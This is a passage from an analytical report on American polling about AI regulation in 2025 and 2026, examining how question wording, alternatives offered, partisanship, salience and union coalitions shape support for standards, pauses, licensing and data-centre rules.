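The other polls give less detail about party differences. RAND compared people by sex, education, age and familiarity with AI, but not by party. Jones describes the guardrails in the Human Artistry Campaign's survey as among the most bipartisan issues in the country. In March 2025, Change Research found that most people in every party supported strict rules. In April 2026, when the question mentioned giving up the lead to China, Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose regulation, though more of them supported it than opposed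 it. The mention of China may have reduced Republican support, or Trump's opposition to the rules may have had time to influence Republicans.

Age divides Americans more than party does on how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of Americans aged 65 or over thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. America's New Majority Project found a similar pattern: only 23% of Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s) saw a Chinese lead as the greater risk. A campaign that relies on the China argument will therefore probably do best among older Republicans.

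### Rules that would bind China too

The China argument is strongest against a rule that binds only American companies. A rule that China also followed would not put American companies at a disadvantage. When Engagious tested arguments for AI safety in August 2026, some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

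Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, reported similar results from a larger poll of about 750 Republican voters in May 2026. Of those polled, 77% supported President Trump negotiating an agreement with China and 9% opposed it. The poll also found that 81% thought the federal government should be able to delay the release of an AI system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

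The question about China also gave a party cue by naming Trump as the negotiator. Without that cue, Republicans were much less keen on working with other countries. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in the same month and found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The near-even split matches the seven-country experiment, in which Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

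Distrust of China is the other obstacle. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were less pessimistic in 2018, giving on average a 48% chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, the highest for any of the five subjects they considered. Supporters of an agreement would therefore have to explain how inspectors could check China's compliance, and no published experiment has tested whether such an explanation would persuade doubters.

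## Mandatory standards, pauses and bans in differently worded questions

Polls about the race with China set an AI rule against a stated drawback. Pollsters can also set one rule against another, and the result then depends heavily on which rules they include, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, questioned 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. It made them choose between two options at a time from mandatory standards, a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation.

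### Three policies in three pairings

The institute described each policy in a short paragraph. With no regulation, AI developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Mandatory standards, which the institute called "regulatory guardrails", would require developers to make their most advanced models safe and secure, for example by preventing people from using them to build biological weapons. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research proved them safe.

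| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

The "ban" is a pause, because it ends once researchers have proved that stronger systems are safe. The institute labels it "an outright ban" in its charts but describes it as temporary in the report's text. A ban with no set end might have received less support.

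Three times as many voters supported this halt when the alternative was no regulation as when it was standards. The same people apparently answered both questions, since AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and result, gives a smaller number of respondents only for two background questions about voting and party leanings. If so, at least 42% of voters chose the halt over no regulation but not over standards.

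Those voters' answers are consistent, because someone can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The 63% includes everyone who would rather have a ban than no regulation, while the 21% includes only people who prefer a ban to standards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure, but the two give very different impressions of public support for a ban.

More voters also chose no regulation when the alternative was a ban (17%) than when it was standards (8%). At least 9% of voters therefore chose no regulation over a ban but not over standards. Campaigners for standards could lose some of these voters if the public came to see standards as a step towards a halt.

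The published wording of these central questions does not support the institute's claim that they presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The description of standards mentions two of the most frightening dangers, biological weapons and AI that evades human control, but no drawback, such as slower innovation or higher prices. The description of no regulation includes no benefit. The 78% to 8% result therefore comes from comparing protection with no stated drawback to a policy with no stated benefit.

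Other questions in the survey mentioned drawbacks. After reading that mandatory cybersecurity measures could burden companies and slow development, 70% supported them and 14% opposed them. After reading that compulsory safety tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% supported the tests and 13% opposed them. Support for mandatory standards therefore seems to remain high when questions mention drawbacks, though probably somewhat below 78%.

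The institute also calls differences between the parties negligible and gives the widest gap as 11 points, on controls over AI exports, but its own results include a gap of 17 points. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The parties were closer on standards, which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose over no regulation, a gap of five points.

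The margin of error for the whole sample is 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,007. Weighting the answers to resemble the electorate therefore made the poll only about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 voters. The respondents also came from web panels that people join by choice, which can cause errors that margins of error don't cover. The main result does seem repeatable. In earlier polls by the same institute, described in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 81% of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation both in states with competitive Senate races and in toss-up House districts.

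### Eight questions about oversight

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

| Oversight | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Safety tests that companies must run before release | Opposing the bill | 71% to 13% |
| More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% |
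| Formal review, which the question compared to that of new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| A formal review process before release | Opposing it | 65% to 19% |
| Standards that the government sets and checks | Standards that companies set and check | 62% to 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Opposing it | 59% to 23% |

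The eight questions are best read as asking about related but different policies, all of which had majority support. Because the policies differ as well as the wording, the 19-point range does not measure the effect of wording alone. The institute says it tested some wordings on separate halves of the sample, but the published results list no smaller sample size for any of these questions.

Government testing for national security risks had the least support of the eight policies, and was the only one with clearly more support among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). The question began with a statement that the federal government was already working with AI companies on such tests, which may have acted as a party cue under a Republican president.

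Support was highest when the institute asked people only whether they agreed with a statement. In these questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. None of the statements included a cost or an opposing argument. The statement about losing control combines a claim about risk with a demand on Congress, so it is unclear which part people agreed with. The off-switch statement did not specify how the switch would work, for example by cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing access to a model.

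The 82% agreement is hard to reconcile with the 21% who chose a ban over standards, since both policies would hold back AI until it was shown to be safe. At least 48% of respondents must have agreed with the statement and also preferred standards to the ban. This may be partly because the statement limits only AI "smarter than humans", which leaves room for progress, while the ban would stop anything stronger than today's systems. The word "ban" and the presence of a moderate alternative probably mattered too.

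Younger voters were less enthusiastic about oversight. Half of those aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, and 74% of the younger group wanted the off switch. In the same group, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 or over.

### How support for a data-centre ban fell by 19 points

The institute asked three similar questions about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Respondents could choose to allow them in their community with no rules for AI, allow them with guardrails on AI, or not allow new ones. The guardrails could include safety and security requirements, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers.

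| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| No data centres or unregulated ones | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| No data centres or ones with guardrails | 38% to 47% | 15% |
| Data centres with guardrails or unregulated ones | 73% to 6% | 20% |

Support for allowing no data centres was 57% when the alternative was an unregulated centre and 38% when it was a centre with guardrails, although the institute described the option of allowing none in the same words both times. As with the AI ban, the same people apparently answered all three questions, so at least 19% of them chose the data centre ban over an unregulated centre but not over one with guardrails.

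Nobody needs to have changed their mind. Suppose that most voters hold one of four fixed rankings:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | No data centre | With guardrails | Unregulated |
| 19% | With guardrails | No data centre | Unregulated |
| 15% | With guardrails | Unregulated | No data centre |
| 6% | Unregulated | With guardrails | No data centre |

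When the alternative is an unregulated centre, the first two groups (57%) choose the ban and the other two (21%) choose the centre. When the alternative has guardrails, only the first group (38%) still chooses the ban. The other three choose the regulated centre, which gives it 40%, or the reported 47% if another 7% of voters, unsure in the first pairing, also choose it. In the last pairing, 72% choose guardrails and 6% choose no rules, within a point of the actual result.

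Other mixtures of rankings would also fit, but the example shows that a change in the options offered can produce the whole 19-point fall without any message persuading anyone. In the example, the fall comes entirely from the second group in the table, who oppose a data centre if the only kind offered is unregulated but accept one if their preferred option is available.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates its result. It reports "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails, but only 47% supported one. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept such a centre, but those respondents had to choose between it and an unregulated centre. When they could refuse, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans accepted the centre by 54% to 29%.

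The result also doesn't show which guardrail persuaded people, and the list did not include electricity bills, one of the most common complaints about data centres. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) covered them. In July 2026, 57% of 2,202 registered voters preferred clear rules, including protection against higher bills, while 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centres. If a project disclosed its electricity use, paid the full cost of its electrical infrastructure and went through a public review, 58% would allow it and 24% would stop it.

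At about the same time, 61% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home, up 12 points in four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. The Annenberg question was about the respondent's own area and did not offer rules as an alternative. Both differences probably contributed to the gap between 61% and 24%.

Persuasive messages show a similar pattern. In December 2025, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America needs data centres to compete with China. One, with a net score of +44, called for building them in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their fair share. The other, with a net score of +4, called for slowing or stopping construction. It also included attacks on billionaires and claims about health, so the 40-point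 difference can't be attributed to the call to slow or stop construction alone.

### Which costs people refuse to accept

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit that takes no corporate donations, designed a survey around trade-offs. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2,036 people took part online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. They first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles presented with a downside, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

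Fathom's *AI Governance* reports broad support for oversight of AI companies even when questions mentioned its drawbacks. Holding companies accountable was rated important by 87% of people even if it created liability risks for the companies, and verifying AI systems by 86% even if it slowed innovation. When people had to choose between two options, the leading answers drew less support. Active support for workers beat letting them adapt to the market by 59% to 32%, and publicly built AI infrastructure beat private companies by 50% to 37%.

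Many respondents were unwilling to give up American control. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most tasks) until the risks were better understood. Only 47% supported international cooperation, and 34% did so if it meant the United States would cede some control. As in the polls on the race with China, more people wanted caution than would give up national advantage for it. The 83% figure therefore overstates support for any slowdown that requires an international agreement.

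Child safety was the public's top priority, but Fathom found people were also split on whether companies should have to verify AI products for children before launch, even if that delayed them, or could release them faster under continuing monitoring.

People can also find an argument against regulation convincing and still support the rules. In a survey of 1,202 adults from the summer of 2025, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, the University of Maryland reports. Majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposed domestic regulations. Three of these covered AI programs that make life-changing decisions, for instance in health care or banking, and two covered deepfakes, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

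### Licensing

Pollsters rarely use the word "licence", but some ask about reviews that companies would have to go through before releasing a system. Three of the AI Policy Institute's eight questions come close to asking about licences. Support was 65% when the question contrasted required with voluntary review, 65% when it included arguments for and against a formal review process, and 68% when it compared the process to the review of new drugs. Neither the objections about red tape nor the comparison with drugs seems to have changed support much. In October 2025, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which like the AI Policy Institute campaigns for limits on AI, reported that about 73% of adults wanted regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

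The AI Policy Institute's three questions left out whether the government could refuse permission, which is the part of licensing that matters most to a company. A company could meet a "required review" by submitting its model, waiting for the report and releasing the model regardless of the findings. The nearest evidence on refusal is ARI's May 2026 poll, in which most Republican voters thought the government should be able to delay the release of systems that experts had already found to be a serious threat. That question didn't test support for making every developer wait for permission.

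Support for licensing also depends on the alternative offered. In one survey, respondents preferred review before release by about three to one when the alternative was voluntary testing or stepping in after problems occur. Fathom's respondents were split when they could choose ongoing monitoring instead. The two surveys asked about different products, but the comparison suggests many people want a safeguard without insisting that it come before release.

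Support may also depend on who does the reviewing. Fathom found that 71% trusted independent experts to make sure that AI has guardrails, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. One reason may be that the institute described company-led standards as having companies judge their own compliance, which people can oppose even if they trust the companies' expertise. Sargent and colleagues found that their respondents trusted international bodies to oversee AI and also favoured public-private partnerships.

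### Audits

Few recent polls ask about audits by name. The closest figures are Fathom's 86% support for verification and the same level of support for independent safety standards in September's Quinnipiac poll. Both questions mentioned slower progress as a drawback. But people could support verification without wanting outsiders to inspect a company's data or wanting a release to depend on the result.

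A more specific question drew less support, though the respondents were officials and not ordinary voters. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that 52% of local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported bias audits for AI used in hiring. The audits would have placed a duty on local employers, which may explain some of the difference from polls that only mention AI companies.

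No published experiment appears to have compared support for the same audit under two descriptions, so the effect of describing it as a fairness or safety measure is unknown. This would be easy to test, since one audit can serve both purposes.

### Pauses

Polls on pausing AI development go back to the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The first question in YouGov (2023) mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the 20,810 American adults who answered, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

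Later that month the pollster split its respondents into three groups. Support was 58% in the group that read a plain question, 61% in the group that read about the letter, and 60% in the group that read reasons on both sides. This is the closest to a randomised test of pause arguments, and the arguments made little difference. Support on the question that mentioned the letter was also eight points lower than in the first poll, so changing the sample affected the result more than changing the wording.

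However, the test was small. If about 1,000 people took part, each group had about 330 and the margin of error for a difference was about seven points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. No group read only the case against a pause. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that partly fills this gap. Support was 69.1% when the question gave the supporters' reasons and 65.9% when it gave the critics' view.

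Another early study, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, tested the effect of media coverage on 300 Americans. Each group of 50 answered questions before and after seeing an item such as a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why AI experiments must pause. The changes in their answers could come partly from answering the same questions twice, and groups of 50 are too small to compare one item with another.

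More recent polls ask about a pause that ends when some condition is met. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a pause until stronger regulations are in place (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). The Future of Life Institute's October survey asked about an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The table compares these with the AI Policy Institute's results and with a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, which is included in a list of surveys by the research project AI Impacts.

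| Poll | Type of halt | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, with the letter | Six months | Opposing it | 69% |
| YouGov, April 2023, plain question | Six months | Opposing it | 58% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023, after arguments on both sides | Pause on AI research | Opposing it | 51% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Until stronger regulations are in place | Opposing it | 67% |
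| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Until proven safe | Opposing it | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Until research proves safety | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Until research proves safety | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Six of the seven figures lie between 51% and 69%, across three years, different pollsters and different reasons for a pause. The exception comes from the AI Policy Institute, whose question was the only one to offer mandatory standards as an alternative, and most respondents chose the standards. Verasight's question presented a pause as a way to get regulation, so people who mainly wanted rules could support it. Campaigners for a pause can therefore expect wide sympathy until a government offers standards as a compromise.

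The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. Well over a third must have supported both, although a company can't develop AI slowly and stop developing it at the same time. Many people probably hold these positions loosely and used both questions to express caution.

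### Slowing AI down and banning smarter-than-human systems

Researchers have also measured support for slowing AI and for banning it with several questions each, so the results depend less on any one wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 American adults in mid-2023, taken from the same survey as the pause question about the critics' view. It averaged agreement with three statements about slowing AI into one score and with three about bans into another, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The proposed bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

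Bullock and colleagues treat slowing as the softer policy, but average support was almost the same, at 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans. People who supported one also tended to support the other (a correlation of 0.64). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, where people had to choose between a mild policy and a strong one, the difference was very large. Asking about each policy separately, as Bullock and colleagues did, measures whether people find it acceptable but is weak evidence of which one they would pick.

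One pair of statements measures people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. The average for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" was 4.90, and the average for the same statement with "oppose" was 3.40. If people had answered consistently, the second average would have been 3.10, as far below the midpoint of 4 as the first was above it. The tendency to agree therefore inflated the answers slightly, but not enough to account for the support.

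Perceived risk was the best predictor of support. Among otherwise similar people, those one standard deviation more worried about AI scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and nearly a point higher on support for bans. People who trusted the government were also more supportive, while people who trusted AI were less so. Conservatives were somewhat more supportive of bans than liberals, but no more supportive of slowing AI. These are correlations, so they don't show that any of these factors caused the differences in support.

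Poll questions about slowing AI can measure different attitudes. AI Impacts lists two 2023 results from polls by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov. In one, 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately". In the other, 62% thought it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. Few people want to be careless, so the first question measures something close to a general preference for caution.

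Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting the government to slow it. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used, 48.9% said development was too fast, but 71.0% supported regulation that slows it. So at least 22% supported the regulation without thinking development was too fast, perhaps because they liked the idea of regulation. By February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

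A smaller survey found much less support for slowing down. In March 2025, Short and Casper asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 AI policies for *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025). Seventeen of the policies had majority support, led by labels on AI-generated content at 91%, but only 38% of respondents supported slowing the overall pace of AI development. Across all 18 policies, 75% of answers were supportive, with 80% among liberal-leaning respondents and 67% among conservative-leaning ones.

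The 38% figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap between it and 71%. The sample may explain some of the gap, since it covered only working adults in three states. The list of 17 specific protections is another likely reason, because people who can support those have less need to call for a general slowdown to register concern. Slowing the "overall pace" would also delay uses of AI that the same people may value.

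## Coalitions for AI rules in the United States in 2026

Pollsters find a majority for almost any AI rule they describe, yet by the start of December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced systems. Passing one usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so it needs votes from both parties. It is also much easier if unions, companies and campaign groups press for the law or at least don't fight it. These groups can back the same rule for different reasons, and opponents can divide them by offering one group what it wants most. Opponents did this in 2026 over data centres and preemption.

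### Where the parties agree

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, which polls for progressive campaigners, had found that 60% wanted more regulation the previous December. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. Support was lowest among independents, perhaps because many follow politics less closely and have no strong view on what the rules should be.

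In late September, AP-NORC found a wider gap between the parties on whether AI is developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it is. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

About eight in ten adults wanted human control to be a priority and about eight in ten wanted the same for protecting workers, so at least six in ten must have wanted both. Campaigners who use safety framing are therefore mostly addressing the same people as those who use fairness-first framing. Those people may still disagree about which problem comes first. When Navigator asked people to pick the two most worrying effects of AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society, such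 as fake content.

Agreement also weakens when people are asked who should be in charge. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they would most trust to do this, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts and 21% picked AI companies. The two results are compatible, since limiting people to three choices lowers every figure and few people dislike the word "bipartisan". But they suggest that many of the 74% supported oversight in general without being firmly attached to an agency.

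In surveys of local policymakers by Hatz and colleagues, the share of Republicans who supported government regulation of AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials supporting regulation, 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Local officials supporting regulation, 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Public: AI is developing too quickly, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
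| Public: more regulation, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

Only the first two rows can be read as a trend, because the others cover different people and questions. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious explanation for why officials changed their minds, but two survey waves can't establish the cause. Republican officials remained less supportive than Democratic ones of specific policies, including rules for companies that develop or deploy AI. In Hatz and colleagues' estimates, that gap didn't clearly narrow between the two years, so wider agreement among politicians that something should be done about AI need not bring more agreement on what to do.

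### Does the issue belong to the Democrats?

A shared majority is harder to keep if one party wins elections with it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a September 2026 survey of 1,074 likely voters, in which 64% said the government needs to regulate AI and 26% preferred to leave it to the free market. The firm also reported that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. (Scott Rasmussen, who ran the Napolitan poll on China, left this firm in 2013.)

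Other polls from the same autumn don't confirm the Democrats' advantage. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey by Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. Iowans split 43% to 43% over which party to trust on AI, and Ohioans preferred Republicans by 43% to 39%. Both states lean Republican, so a tie in Iowa may be a fairly good result for Democrats. AP-NORC also let people answer "neither", which can hide a lead that appears when they have to choose.

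If Democrats gained votes from AI, Republican leaders would have a reason to describe AI rules as a Democratic project, and Democrats would have less reason to accept a compromise bill and share the credit. This is less likely for now because politicians in either party can still try to win over the 39% who trust neither party.

### How much voters care

In July 2026, 2% of likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% named it second, according to Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). That total of 4% compares with 45% for the cost of living and 30% for political corruption. The survey offered 1,004 voters a list of 16 issues, so each issue would have drawn about 12% if voters had spread their two choices evenly.

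Low salience makes a large majority much less useful. Suppose that 70% of voters oppose a bill, and that the 4% who rank AI as their first or second issue hold the same mix of views as everyone else. Then only about 3% of voters both oppose the bill and rank AI that high. Those voters could still decide a close race, but a senator with a safe seat can ignore them, while a company whose profits depend on the bill will pay attention to it.

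AI rose quickly as a public priority after that. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and the share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%). The rise began before the September debate about extinction and continued through it, so the debate caused at most part of the increase. Navigator's 21% can't be compared with Puck's 4%, because Navigator lets people pick five issues and Puck only two.

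Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. Voters in both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation started by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI safety, so the sponsor had no reason to want AI to rank last.

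Questions about voting behaviour tend to give a more favourable picture. In Inquire's survey, more than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said that a Senate candidate's support for AI safety measures would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. Such questions ask about one issue at a time, and people can answer "more likely" just to show that they like the policy. They may say the same about lower taxes and cheaper medicine, then vote for their usual party.

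### What happens when party leaders take sides

Voters with no settled view on an issue often adopt their party's position. President Trump opposes new federal rules for AI, yet most Republicans want more regulation. Either they know his position and reject it, or they have not heard it yet.

Puck's survey points towards the second explanation. 30% of respondents approved of Trump's handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure. Only 3% were unsure about his handling of the economy, immigration and foreign policy. Voters evidently know much less about what the president is doing on AI than about the rest of his record, and many Republicans who want regulation may not know that he disagrees.

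The existing evidence on party cues and AI is correlational. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want companies to adjust the output of AI systems, whether for accuracy, safety or another purpose. These differences match what the parties' leaders say, and the researchers suggest that the leaders help shape opinion, but the leaders could instead be following their voters.

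No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned Americans to read that different parties or leaders support or oppose the same AI rule. A useful experiment would randomly assign Republicans to four groups that all read about mandatory safety tests. One group would read nothing about politicians, and the other three would read that Trump supports the tests, that he opposes them, or that Democratic leaders support them. With 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups would be about six points. Recruiting that many Republicans would take a general population sample of roughly 5,000 people, which is large for a survey experiment but less than half the size of the one Battiston and colleagues ran in three countries.

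If a clear signal from Trump cut Republican support for more regulation from 61% to 40%, overall support would fall by about eight points, from 66% to 58%, since Republicans are about two-fifths of the public. Most Americans would still want more regulation, but Republican senators answer to Republican voters, and a rule that 40% of those voters support would probably not get 60 votes in the Senate.

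### Unions, data centres and safety rules

Unions disagree about AI, although they seem natural partners for anyone making a fairness case for AI rules. They disagree because AI threatens some members' jobs and creates work for others. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) describes some unions concentrating on protections for workers while the building trades already benefit from data centre construction.

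| Organisation | Main argument | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades unions, such as the electricians and plumbers | Growth: data centres bring well-paid construction jobs | No moratoriums on data centres, with agreed standards for building them |
| AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions | Fairness: employers should not use AI against workers | Limits on surveillance of workers and a human check on health-care decisions |
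| Teamsters, who represent many drivers | Safety and fairness: driverless vehicles endanger the public and remove jobs | A safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck |
| American Federation of Teachers | Safety: AI agents could escape human control | Priority for AI safety in policy |
| Dockworkers' and flight attendants' unions | Fairness: technology and fossil-fuel companies are writing the law | Rejection of a bill that would speed up permits for data centres |

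The coalition in the first row is the most awkward for supporters of strict rules. In September 2026, the unions representing electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet-metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data-centre operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the alliance offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centres in 2027, and hopes in return to prevent moratoriums. It began with campaigns in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The president of the electricians' union argued that blanket bans would threaten "good middle-class jobs".

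The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people had an unfavourable opinion of data centres and 18% a favourable one. Nichols reports that opinion reverses when data centres pledge to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The AI Policy Institute found a similar change when it asked about a data centre with guardrails, but people who agree to a pledge in a poll are assuming that it will be kept. When data centres were on the ballot in November, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 measures. Those measures presumably appeared mostly in places where people were already angry, so the results don't show how an average community would vote.

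Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell University, on why unions will not all agree: "One loses, the other might gain." The AFL-CIO includes unions on both sides, so it accepts data centers while trying to regulate AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, said in October that "data centers will be built". The federation is writing its own AI bill, Stanciuc reports, and presses states to restrict how employers and insurers use the technology. Its Tech Institute also works on policy briefs with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates for workers' rights. One brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI.

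This position is compatible with safety rules. A law that makes a company test a model before release, or pay for an audit, does not stop construction, so electricians keep their jobs. A moratorium on construction would put them out of work. The bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt all new data centres until AI safeguards are in place. Supporters may see the halt as a way to force Congress to act, but it gives building workers who do not object to the safeguards a strong reason to fight the bill.

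The Iowa and Ohio survey suggests that safety rules can attract large majorities when nobody links them to construction. Inquire surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio, and all ten of its proposals won at least 73% in both states. Keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands got 94% in Iowa and 93% in Ohio, and government safety testing before release got 85% and 87%. In each state, 67% preferred "reasonable AI safety measures", even if the United States is not always first in the AI race, to putting innovation first with fewer rules.

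These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the word "reasonable" makes the first option hard to refuse and the memo doesn't say who paid for the poll. None of the six proposals that Stanciuc names is about jobs, so the AFL-CIO can learn little from the survey about its own priorities. The claim that the parties don't divide over rules is also too strong. Iowa Republicans chose safety measures by 50% to 39%. If about 200 of the Iowans polled were Republicans, that lead has a margin of error of about 13 points, so they may have been evenly split. On the same assumption, about 78% of the other Iowans polled chose safety measures, 28 points more than among Republicans. Ohio Republicans favoured safety measures more clearly, by 56% to 38%.

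Some unions have gone further than the federation. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Teachers face far less threat of immediate replacement than drivers do, and a safety argument lets their union present AI as an issue that affects everyone. The union's use of this argument is also a reason to doubt that safety and fairness campaigners must be rivals.

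The split became a legislative fight late in the year. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would speed up permits for industrial projects, including data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* that the building trades strongly support the bill, while the dockworkers, the flight attendants, a nurses' union, the National Education Association and several public-employee unions oppose it. Johnson, who runs a climate news site, also opposes the bill. In their letter, the dockworkers accept the need for an efficient permit process but object to shorter environmental reviews, less time for communities to be heard and data centres on public land. Because these objections concern particular clauses, Congress could meet some of them without giving up the building jobs.

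Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public dislike of AI puts the construction unions that companies depend on in a good position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits. That would require electricians to risk some of their own work for the sake of office workers in other unions. The alliance with OpenAI suggests that the electricians' leaders have so far preferred to bargain over how data centres are built.

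### The dispute over preemption

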